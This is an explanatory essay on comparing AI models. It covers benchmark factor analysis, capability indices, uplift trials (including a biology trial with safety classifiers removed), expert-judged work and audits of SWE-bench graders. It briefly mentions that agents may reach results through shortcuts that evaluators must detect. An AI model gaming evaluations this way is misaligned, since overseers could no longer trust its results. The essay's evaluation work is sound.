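Suppose a researcher tests children aged 6 to 16 in reading, arithmetic and drawing. All three scores rise with age, so one factor explains most of the variation and reliably distinguishes the oldest children from the youngest. Among the ten-year-olds, it explains much less and may not help identify the one who is best at arithmetic. A factor calculated from models released years apart could have the same weakness, because those models differ enormously in size, training data and training methods.

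Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested how much of the common factor reflects a model's size, meaning its number of parameters (the values it learns in training). The data covered 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. A conventional factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks share. Model size alone accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns concludes that such methods wrongly treat scale as a capability.

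The results support a weaker conclusion. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the agreement remained. The thesis's preferred model includes size and rescales the scores with a logistic curve. In that model, the dominant factor splits into two large ones, which account for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. Rescaling alone produces almost the same split (41% and 37%), so the split is probably not evidence about size. The preferred model also predicted scores on unseen tasks with less error than a method using principal components, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

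Larger models may score higher because they are more capable in general, so size is not necessarily a rival explanation either. Kearns did not examine release date, which could matter more over several years because newer models improve in many ways at once.

The sample of models limits what any factor analysis can find. If every current model can do something, or none can, that ability doesn't separate them and no factor will represent it. The ADeLe Team, which developed an alternative method, says this limit and the narrow choice of benchmarks explain why different studies have found one, two and three factors in language models. The point is sound, even though the team has its own method to promote. The problem is worst when comparing the current leaders, because their abilities overlap the most.

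In Ho and colleagues' figures, the ten best models at the end of 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other on the paper's original scale, or roughly five points on the published index. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so these models, which came from several companies, were within about four months of progress of each other.

### The mix of tasks

An average also depends on how many tasks of each kind a benchmark contains. The newsletter Understanding Robots gives an example from RoboDojo, a robotics benchmark built by academics from the University of Hong Kong, UC Berkeley, Tsinghua and other institutions. Its simulated part has 42 tasks in five categories: generalization, precision, long-horizon, memory and open tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, briefly led the ranking, ahead of models that companies had built specifically for robots.

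Astra did very well on tasks that need some "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. It struggled with precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models were better at precision but could not handle changes in what a task meant. According to the newsletter, adding a couple more tasks of the kind Astra found hard might have put another model first.

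Suppose, with invented success rates, that 20 of the 42 tasks need book smarts and 22 need precision:

| | Book smarts | Precision | Average on 42 tasks | Average with two more precision tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 92% | 30% | 59.5% | 58.2% |
| Robot specialist | 45% | 70% | 58.1% | 58.6% |

Neither model has changed, and anyone who compared them on each category separately would have reached the same verdict before and after. A factory that needs tubes put in racks should pick the specialist either way. RoboDojo has since separated agent systems such as Astra from the specialised models on its simulation leaderboard, which is sensible but doesn't help a buyer choose between the two types.

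The Epoch Capabilities Index weights benchmarks by a statistical fit instead of counting them equally, but it has a similar weakness. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. They also think their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Their predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and for Gemini models on a test involving images. Adding coding tests would therefore tend to favour Claude, and adding image tests would tend to favour Gemini.

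Epoch AI says that highly specialised models may get a low index value even if they are very capable in their field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

Robotics also gives some support to the view that language-model scores move together because of what developers optimise for, rather than because of a single ability. Understanding Robots argues that the main language-model companies all optimise for coding and agent work, whereas robotics companies often tune their machines for particular tasks. It adds that nobody has found a comparable overall measure for robots. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot beat the human world record for 100 metres. But the robots in that race didn't slow down at the end as a person would. They ran into a barrier, and one caught fire.

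### An order without distances

Even a correct ranking doesn't show how far apart the models are. Judging whether one release was a bigger leap than another, or whether progress is speeding up, requires a scale on which equal steps stand for equal amounts, as on a thermometer. Sceptics of AI progress charts call this the "y-axis" problem.

Raw benchmark scores don't measure how much better one model is than another. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but not 50% better. The difference between two scores depends on how many questions the test's author included at each level of difficulty. If 60 problems in a set of 300 all need the same technique, a model that learns it gains 20 percentage points at once, which looks the same on a chart as a broad improvement in mathematics.

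Epoch AI claims more for its index. It describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Those distances, however, depend on the choice of a logistic curve. Other S-shaped curves can also describe benchmark data, and they space the models differently. Take three successive models that score 50%, 90% and 99% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and compare the logistic curve with the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, another standard choice:

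| Step | Gain under the logistic curve | Gain under the normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 90% to 99% | 2.40 | 1.04 |

If the models were released at equal intervals, progress sped up slightly under the logistic curve and slowed by about a fifth under the normal curve. The models rank in the same order in both columns.

Defenders of the index can partly answer this objection. With dozens of benchmarks of different difficulty, few comparisons rest on scores near 99%, so the choice of curve mostly affects small gaps and has little effect on the trend over years. Ho and colleagues also suggest interpreting the scale by reference to familiar models. By their figures, o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5, a comparison that makes sense to someone who has used all three. But calling it "halfway" still assumes that steps on the scale are equal, and people's impressions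 of the models may be too vague to check that.

Even a perfect scale for answering benchmark questions would not measure the ability behind the answers. Benchmark makers also adapt to the models. Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In the following months, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and researchers published many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Some of the apparent acceleration could come from tests that suit the new models better. When the team ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average, and they recommend combining it with other evidence.

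Scales with natural units solve only part of this. METR's time horizon is measured in minutes, which don't depend on a choice of curve in the same way. Under the conversion formula in Ho and colleagues' paper, the rise from GPT-4's capability score of 1.60 to GPT-5's 2.65 corresponds to a 48-fold increase in time horizon. The same progress looks linear on one scale and exponential on the other, and neither scale can establish how much more capable GPT-5 is. Someone who needs to know the size of an improvement usually does better to measure what they care about directly, such as hours saved, money earned or successful cyberattacks.

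### Keeping a profile

Another way to address the y-axis problem is to define each level before testing any model. ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", does this with 18 scales, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences. Each scale has a rubric that describes how much of the capability a task demands. Testers use the rubrics to grade every task in a benchmark, run a model on the tasks, and plot its success rate against the level of demand on each scale, which produces a profile of 18 curves.

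A buyer can grade her own tasks with the same rubrics. If her work demands a high level of quantitative reasoning but little specialist knowledge, a model whose success rate drops at low levels of the reasoning scale is a poor choice, even if it has strong specialist knowledge. New models don't shift the scales, whereas a model's Epoch index value can change when new results for other models are added.

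The ADeLe Team tested the method on 15 models by predicting whether each would succeed on individual tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored between 0.73 and 0.85 for kinds of task the method had not seen before. The predictions for GPT-4o scored 0.88 on familiar kinds of task and only slightly lower, 0.85, on unfamiliar ones. The team also compared what the makers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with what the tasks demanded. The overlap was 40% at best, and nine benchmarks had none.

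These results are good, but they cover only older models. The most advanced model in the set was OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, and the team says ADeLe needs new versions for current models and agents. The rubrics also don't fully solve the y-axis problem. They define each level, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

A profile can also describe a group of models. If two models each solve 80 problems out of 100 but fail on entirely different ones, someone who always knew which model to ask could solve all 100. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) plots the best result a set of models could achieve at each level of spending if the right model answered each question.

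Researchers ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question. Choosing the ideal model for each question led to 54% fewer errors on average than using each benchmark's best single model, at the same cost. With several attempts per question and a judge who always picked out a correct answer when there was one, the reduction was 82%. Ideal choices could also match the best model's accuracy at 85% lower cost.

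The 54% figure gives a lot of weight to benchmarks that were nearly saturated. On a C++ coding test, accuracy rose from 95.1% to 99.3%, an 86% reduction in errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder test of agents, it rose from 40.8% to 49.0%, a reduction of only 14%. Average accuracy across all 16 benchmarks rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, so the average error rate fell by a little over a third.

More importantly, nobody can choose this well in practice. The calculation assumes that the chooser knows each model's true chance of success on every question, and the 82% figure also assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and costs nothing. The team did correct for one serious bias, which came from picking the model that did best in ten runs. This rewards luck as well as skill, and it had inflated accuracy by up to 8.7% and cost by up to 88%. Nearly all the authors work at Martian, which develops software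 for routing questions between models, so they have an interest in finding a large gap. The frontier is best read as an upper limit, and as evidence that the second-best model on average may be the best one for a sizeable part of the work.

### When one number is enough

A combined number is enough when the gap between models is much larger than any change a different mix of benchmarks could make. It can compare a current model with one from two years ago, or show the direction and rough pace of frontier progress over several years. On the Epoch index, a lead of 14 points, about a year of progress, is unlikely to depend on the mix of benchmarks. The ten best models at the end of 2025 were within about five points of each other, and a lead smaller than that should not decide a purchase. The exact cut-off is a judgment, but a tester who has the underlying scores can check a lead by leaving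 out one type of task at a time and recalculating. If the leader changes, she needs to know which type of task matters for the job.

An overall score is the wrong measure for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, even when the gap between models is large. A model specialised in finding software vulnerabilities could have a modest overall score and still exceed the threshold for cyberattacks, while a model with a much higher score could fall below it. Evaluators need tests of the specific capability the threshold covers.

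## Choosing evaluations by domain, cost and precision

Before choosing tests, a tester should write down the claim the comparison must support. METR (2026) did this when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release. It set out to judge whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It also stated what it wasn't judging, such as whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds.

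A buyer can do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose a software company wants a model to help maintain its billing system. It could test the claim that its senior engineers will accept model B's changes to the billing code at a rate at least 10 percentage points higher than model A's. This claim specifies the models, the work, the judges and the smallest difference that would affect the purchase, whereas "Model B is the best coding model" is too vague to test. The 10-point threshold also determines how precise the tests have to be.

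The claim should make clear whether the model will work alone or with people. In *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues distinguish whether an agent can automate a task from whether it can augment a person's work. A model that finishes more tasks alone may still be the worse assistant, for instance if its work is hard to check.

The tester can then list the domains the claim covers. For the billing system, these might be repairs to old code, new features, code review and written explanations for customers. Old and new code should be listed separately. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company and found that adopting AI raised their output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimate was 12%, which was not statistically significant. Any domain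 the tester can't afford to test should stay on the list so that readers can see the gap.

### Tests that a computer can score

The cheapest evaluations are sets of questions with fixed answers, such as the 448 science questions of GPQA. If a model writes 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per question at an assumed price of $25 per million, one run costs about $112. Two models scoring around 87% would have to differ by about four points for the gap to be unlikely to be due to chance.

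Agent tasks are closer to real work, and a program can still check the outcome. One of the five tasks METR gave Claude Opus 5.5 was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

These tests can be very expensive. Chen and colleagues report that several agents each cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits to evaluate on the ExploitBench benchmark, not counting the engineering work to set up and maintain the test. Evaluators also have to check how an agent reached its result, in case it took a shortcut. Agents produce far too many records for people to read, so evaluators search them with AI tools, which also make mistakes.

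A more expensive benchmark isn't necessarily more precise. A benchmark with 100 agent tasks, each run once, can distinguish two models only if their success rates differ by at least about 14 percentage points, assuming both are near 50%. More runs per task help somewhat, but they also multiply the cost.

A program can also check only what it was written to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a March 2026 note whose main finding, given in its title, is that many code changes that pass the coding benchmark SWE-bench would not be merged into their intended projects. Code can pass every test and still be badly organised or hard to maintain. A high score on automated tasks is therefore evidence that a model can produce working code in the test harness, but not that a company would want to keep the code.

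### Work that experts judge

Having experts judge the work addresses this problem directly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, Epoch AI, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its Capabilities Index. A ranking could not have revealed this, because it always puts some model first, even if none is good enough.

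When every model fails, a pass mark doesn't show which one is best, so a buyer choosing between them also needs graded scores or side-by-side judgments. The pass mark reflects Epoch AI's own standard, and a company with less demanding work might find some of the same models good enough.

These tests tend to use few tasks because most of their cost is the experts' time. With 60 tasks per model and acceptance rates near 50%, two models must differ by about 18 percentage points for the test to detect the gap. Experts can also disagree about the same work or recognise a model's style, so at least two should judge each piece without knowing which model produced it.

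### The biology trial

Leading models outperform experts on written tests about laboratory procedures, which has raised concerns that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial to test whether that ability helps novices in a real laboratory. They describe the trial as the largest and longest of its kind.

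The team recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. A statistician assigned them at random to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and switch between them. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

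For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus formed the core series. Staff gave participants objectives but no protocols, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

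Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few participants succeeded, the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the control group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the team divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

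The team then pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. The pooled estimate is weaker evidence than the planned comparison because the team added it afterwards to deal with the low completion rates.

The main problem was that the tasks were much harder than the team expected. It had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters were less optimistic, but still predicted 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

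Several factors could explain why models that scored so well on benchmarks helped so little. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of their cells might have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

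The trial can't show which model helped most, because participants could use all of them. A trial comparing two good models would probably need many more people, since the difference between them is likely to be smaller than the difference between having AI and not having it. The results are also specific to models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using them as a worst-case estimate. But the upper limit of 2.62 is evidence that a very large average benefit to novices from those models is unlikely, and a multiple-choice test couldn't have provided that evidence.

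### METR's developer trial and its follow-up

METR's trial of AI coding tools in early 2025 is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows why testers shouldn't rely on users' impressions. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. This design gets more information from a small group than assigning each person to one condition, because it lets METR compare each developer's work with and without AI.

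Most participants chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to Davison's IBM article *Does AI really make coding faster?*, they expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, which only just excludes zero.

In August 2025, METR began a larger study with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

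METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so nobody knew exactly how long each task had taken.

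This problem gets worse as models improve, because fewer people will agree to work without AI as they find it more useful. The tasks that would show the largest benefit are the first to drop out of the study.

Testers who want to compare models can avoid the problem by giving every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and asked all of them to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. Each had eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

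This is a better example for a buyer to follow than either of METR's earlier studies, because it compares two products directly and nobody can select favourable tasks. But it covers only one task. Fable 5 might have a much smaller advantage in designing an experiment, for example, and a tester would need several fixed tasks to find out. It is also an early research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its full papers.

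### Records of real use

Companies that already use AI can also use their own records as evidence. At the company He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they enter the product. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

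Monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. But other things had also changed at the company, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Most of the gain came gradually, as developers used the tools more.

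The estimated effect depends heavily on the statistical method. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, estimates range from about 14% to 42%, and the lower ones are not clearly different from zero. More data of the same kind would not settle this, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the most productive ones tended to start early.

The researchers also checked whether developers had gamed the target. Pull requests got larger, not smaller, and working more days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the count of merged pull requests didn't capture the strain on code review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Monthly spending per developer on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 in nine months. The company had unusually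 favourable conditions, including no limits on AI spending, so other companies should probably expect smaller gains.

These records can't show which model was better, because Anthropic released three major models during the study and the logs didn't record which one a developer was using. The researchers tried to estimate the effect of each release and added a fake release in August 2025 as a check. The fake release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so the method was probably picking up the general rise in AI use. A company that wants to compare models this way should assign them to developers at random.

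What the records count also matters. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Under standard economic assumptions, and if a line of code is worth as much as before, he estimates that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

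People also take on different work once they have AI. METR distinguishes between uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. Suppose an analyst uses AI to build ten charts in a day, each of which would have taken her a day by hand. AI has made her ten times as fast at this task, but the value of her work has risen much less than tenfold, because without AI she would have built only the two charts that anyone reads.

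Evaluators can ask people about value directly, but the answers may be badly wrong. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR is sceptical of the size of this effect, and the developers in its 2025 trial misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

### Cost, precision and relevance

| Kind of evaluation and example | Cost | Smallest difference it can detect | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support |
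|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with fixed answers (GPQA) | About $100 per model (rough estimate) | About 4 points, for scores near 87% | A answers more graduate-level science questions correctly than B | A is a better research assistant |
| Agent tasks scored by software (ExploitBench) | Tens of thousands of dollars for some agents, plus engineering | About 14 points with 100 tasks, for success rates near 50% | A completes more tasks of this kind in this harness | A's work is good enough to use |
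| Open-ended work judged by experts (Epoch AI's work tasks) | Mainly the experts' time | About 18 points with 60 tasks, for acceptance rates near 50% | None of the six models meets Epoch AI's employee standard | None would be good enough for another employer |
| Uplift study (the biology trial) | About 22,600 hours of participants' time for all models together | A doubling of the odds would probably go undetected | Mid-2025 models probably gave novices at most a modest benefit on average | One model helps novices more than another, or newer models are safe |
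| Records of real use (He and colleagues) | Small if the records exist, apart from access and analysis | Depends on the method: estimates of the same effect range from 14% to 42% | Adopting AI probably raised output at this company | A particular model caused the rise |

(The hours for the biology trial assume 153 participants and the average attendance of 37 four-hour sessions. The detectable differences for the first three kinds are calculations for a simple comparison of two models.)

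The biology trial is the most expensive and relevant test in the table, but also one of the least precise. It took more than 20,000 hours of laboratory work and could not establish whether AI helps novices at all, because it had only 153 participants, they differed a lot in skill, and very few finished. With GPQA, a tester can spend about $200, or $100 per model, to distinguish two models whose scores are five points apart. The trial is still more useful for a decision about biological weapons, because a rough measure of what people can do in a laboratory is more relevant than a precise measure of how well a model answers exam questions.

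But more expensive evaluations are not always more relevant. An expensive agent benchmark may have little to do with a buyer's work, while a company that already keeps good records can learn something directly relevant by paying an analyst to study them.

### Using cheap and costly tests together

A tester with a limited budget can run the cheap tests on every candidate and reserve the costly ones for models that still have a realistic chance of being chosen. The cut-off should be lenient, because no later test can correct the mistake of dropping the best model, whereas keeping a weak one for another round only costs money. Safety evaluators face a different risk if they skip a costly test because a model scored low on a cheap one. They should do so only if they have tried hard to get the model's best performance and the score is far below the level that would cause concern.

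The results of the costly tests also show how far to trust the cheap ones. Hong's test at Epoch AI showed that a model can lead the Capabilities Index and still fall short of an employee on that organisation's tasks. In the biology trial, models with expert-level scores on written tests gave novices only a modest benefit, if any. These results don't necessarily apply to models that score much higher than the ones tested, so the costly tests have to be repeated from time to time.

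To find out whether a cheap screening test ranks models correctly, the tester needs results from both the screening and the costly expert review for several models. If only the top scorers reach the expert review, their screening scores will all be similar, and even a good screening test may seem unrelated to the final results. It helps to include at least one model that did badly in the screening, because if experts like its work, the screening test was measuring the wrong thing.

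### An example budget for three models

Suppose the company with the billing system has $50,000 to spend on choosing between models A, B and C, and its engineers' time costs $100 an hour. The prices and results in this example are invented.

The company starts with four question sets covering programming and written explanation. Each set costs $100 per model, or $1,200 in total for the three models. No model has a disqualifying weakness. The company then spends $8,000 of engineering time turning 100 past repairs to its billing code into automated tests. Each model attempts each repair three times at $10 per attempt, which adds $9,000. Model A succeeds on 64% of attempts, B on 61% and C on 47%. The company had decided beforehand to drop any model more than 15 points behind the leader, so it drops C.

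Next, senior engineers judge the changes that A and B propose for 60 open-ended tasks. Two engineers each spend half an hour on every change, so each change costs $110, including the model's attempt, and the total for both models is $13,200. The company spends another $2,200 to have them judge C's work on 20 of the tasks, as a check on the screening.

| | Automated repairs completed | Changes that engineers accept |
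|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| B | 61% | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| C | 47% | 5 of 20 (25%) |

C's result suggests that dropping it was reasonable, although 20 tasks could reveal only a large mistake. B leads A by 17 points, but the 95% interval runs from 1 point behind to 34 points ahead. The company has $16,400 left and could spend most of it in either of two ways.

One option is a small uplift study in which twenty engineers spend a day on the same task, half with A and half with B, at a cost of $16,000. This would measure how much the model helps the company's staff, which is what the company ultimately cares about. But engineers differ a lot in speed, which would make the result imprecise. If a typical engineer is about 1.6 times as fast or as slow as the average, the result would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, and the company would probably miss even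 a 30% advantage.

The other is to have the engineers judge A and B on 60 more tasks for $13,200. This is the better choice here. In total, they accept 42 of A's 120 changes (35%) and 59 of B's (49%). B's lead is now 14 points, with an interval from 2 to 27. (The company should decide in advance when it will add tasks, because stopping as soon as the result looks favourable makes false leads more likely. The intervals also ignore the fact that both models had the same tasks, which would probably make them narrower.)

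If the prices are similar, the company should buy B. It hasn't established its original claim of a 10-point lead, because the true lead could be as small as two points. The remaining $3,200 would pay for some follow-up analysis. For the first few months, the company could give a randomly chosen group of engineers model A instead of B and compare how much of each group's work reviewers accept.

The company's automated tests identified C as the weakest model but put A slightly ahead of B, contrary to the engineers' judgment. When a new model comes out, the company can run these tests for $3,000, since it has already paid for the set-up. If the new model scores far below B, the company can probably ignore it, but if the two are within about 15 points, it should ask the engineers.

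### Whether independent evaluators can afford this

One objection is that this procedure favours those with the most money. If convincing evidence requires expensive agent tests and months of work with human participants, only AI developers and a few well-funded organisations may be able to produce it. The public would then depend on companies to test their own products, and companies have an incentive to choose tests on which their models do well.

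Chen and colleagues share this concern and expect that as evaluations get more expensive, independent evaluators' ability to take part will increasingly depend on funding. Evaluators also need sufficient access to the models, including the written reasoning that agents produce as they work. Leading developers now release only summaries of that reasoning. Evaluators must also be able to publish their findings without fear of retaliation.

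METR's recent work shows how much an outside evaluation depends on the developer's consent. For the evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR had ten business days of access to the model under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

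Independent evaluators would do better to concentrate their money where it makes the most difference than to rely on cheap benchmarks. Cheap benchmarks would keep more evaluators in the field, but they wouldn't provide the evidence that important claims need. Most comparisons don't need a trial with 153 people, and outsiders can still run question sets for a few hundred dollars. They can also share the cost of building agent tasks, which is a large part of the total, although public tasks may end up in training data.

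Companies that use AI are another source of independent evidence, because they have their own records and don't need a developer's permission to study them. The company that supplied data for He and colleagues' study had no part in the analysis or writing. Chen and colleagues urge organisations that deploy AI to share what they learn.

None of this solves the problem for dangerous capabilities in models that are not yet public. Customers have no records for these models, and outsiders can test only what the developer allows. More funding would help, but outside evaluators also need guaranteed access and the right to publish what they find.

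## Checking a benchmark for faults before relying on it

An audit of a benchmark can start by reviewing a sample of tasks, then examine the failures that strong models share, check the grader, and look for memorised answers and shortcuts. The last step is to recompute the ranking without the suspect tasks. Each step can give a reason to drop the benchmark for that comparison. The thresholds below are judgments, not established standards, and should be stricter when models score near the maximum, because faults then account for a larger share of the failures.

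### Read a random sample of tasks

The reader, or an expert she hires, should try each sampled task before looking at the stored answer. She can then check whether the instructions contain everything a solver needs, whether the stored answer is right, and whether the task belongs to the domain she cares about.

Checking a small sample of tasks reliably reveals only common faults. If an evaluator reads 30 tasks and finds nothing wrong, up to about 10% of the benchmark could still be faulty. If nine of the 30 are faulty, the true share is probably somewhere between 15% and 50%. A sensible rule is to drop the benchmark if the estimated share of faulty tasks is more than half of the best model's failure rate. If that model fails 15% of the tasks and about 10% seem to be faulty, most of its failures may come from faulty tasks.

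Finding no errors in a sample of questions is weaker evidence in difficult subjects, because experts miss errors too. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* conservatively assumed that 10% of the problems in that advanced mathematics benchmark had errors. Epoch AI later had to correct or remove 42% of the problems.

### Examine the tasks that strong models fail

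Faults that reject correct answers are easiest to find among the tasks that all the strong models fail. A task is especially suspect if models from different developers give the same "wrong" answer. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem whose wording contained an error. Several models had answered the problem correctly as worded, but the grader had marked them wrong.

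OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a larger audit of failures. Each SWE-bench task comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. A program runs tests that the model never sees, many of them written for the original human fix. The model passes only if its change passes every test. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

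In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks, so it selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

Of the 138 tasks reviewed, 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. A correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one human fix had solved three separate problems with a mathematical function, but the description mentioned only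 one of them. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI reviewed, which it chose because o3 often failed them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and this is a minimum because the engineers did not review the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Even 16.4% is serious for a comparison of leading models. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

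If most of the shared failures come from faults in the benchmark, it is unsuitable for comparing the strongest models, though it may still distinguish between weaker ones.

### Test the grader in both directions

An audit of failures cannot find wrong answers that pass, so the reader also has to test the grader. The grader should accept the stored solution and a correct solution by someone who has not seen the tests. It should reject an empty answer and a half-finished one. If an AI model does the grading, an expert can read the cases where two AI graders disagree.

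A grader that rejects stored solutions or accepts empty ones is broken, and the benchmark shouldn't be used until someone repairs it. Results on independent solutions take more judgment to interpret. If the grader rejects two out of 20 correct ones, its error rate may be about as high as the failure rate of a model that scores 90%, which would make the benchmark useless for comparing models at that level.

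SWE-bench Pro had both kinds of fault. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, partly because OpenAI had found fewer signs of memorised answers in Pro. Pro's tasks are longer and more realistic, and the best score on the 731 public ones rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

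An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. AI agents repeatedly examined the code and ran tests, and then a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers judged each task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

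The two groups differed most over tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the two estimates are almost the same, at about 25% and 23%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by someone who independently checked the entire set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. So OpenAI is not the only source for the claim that around a fifth of the tasks reject correct work.

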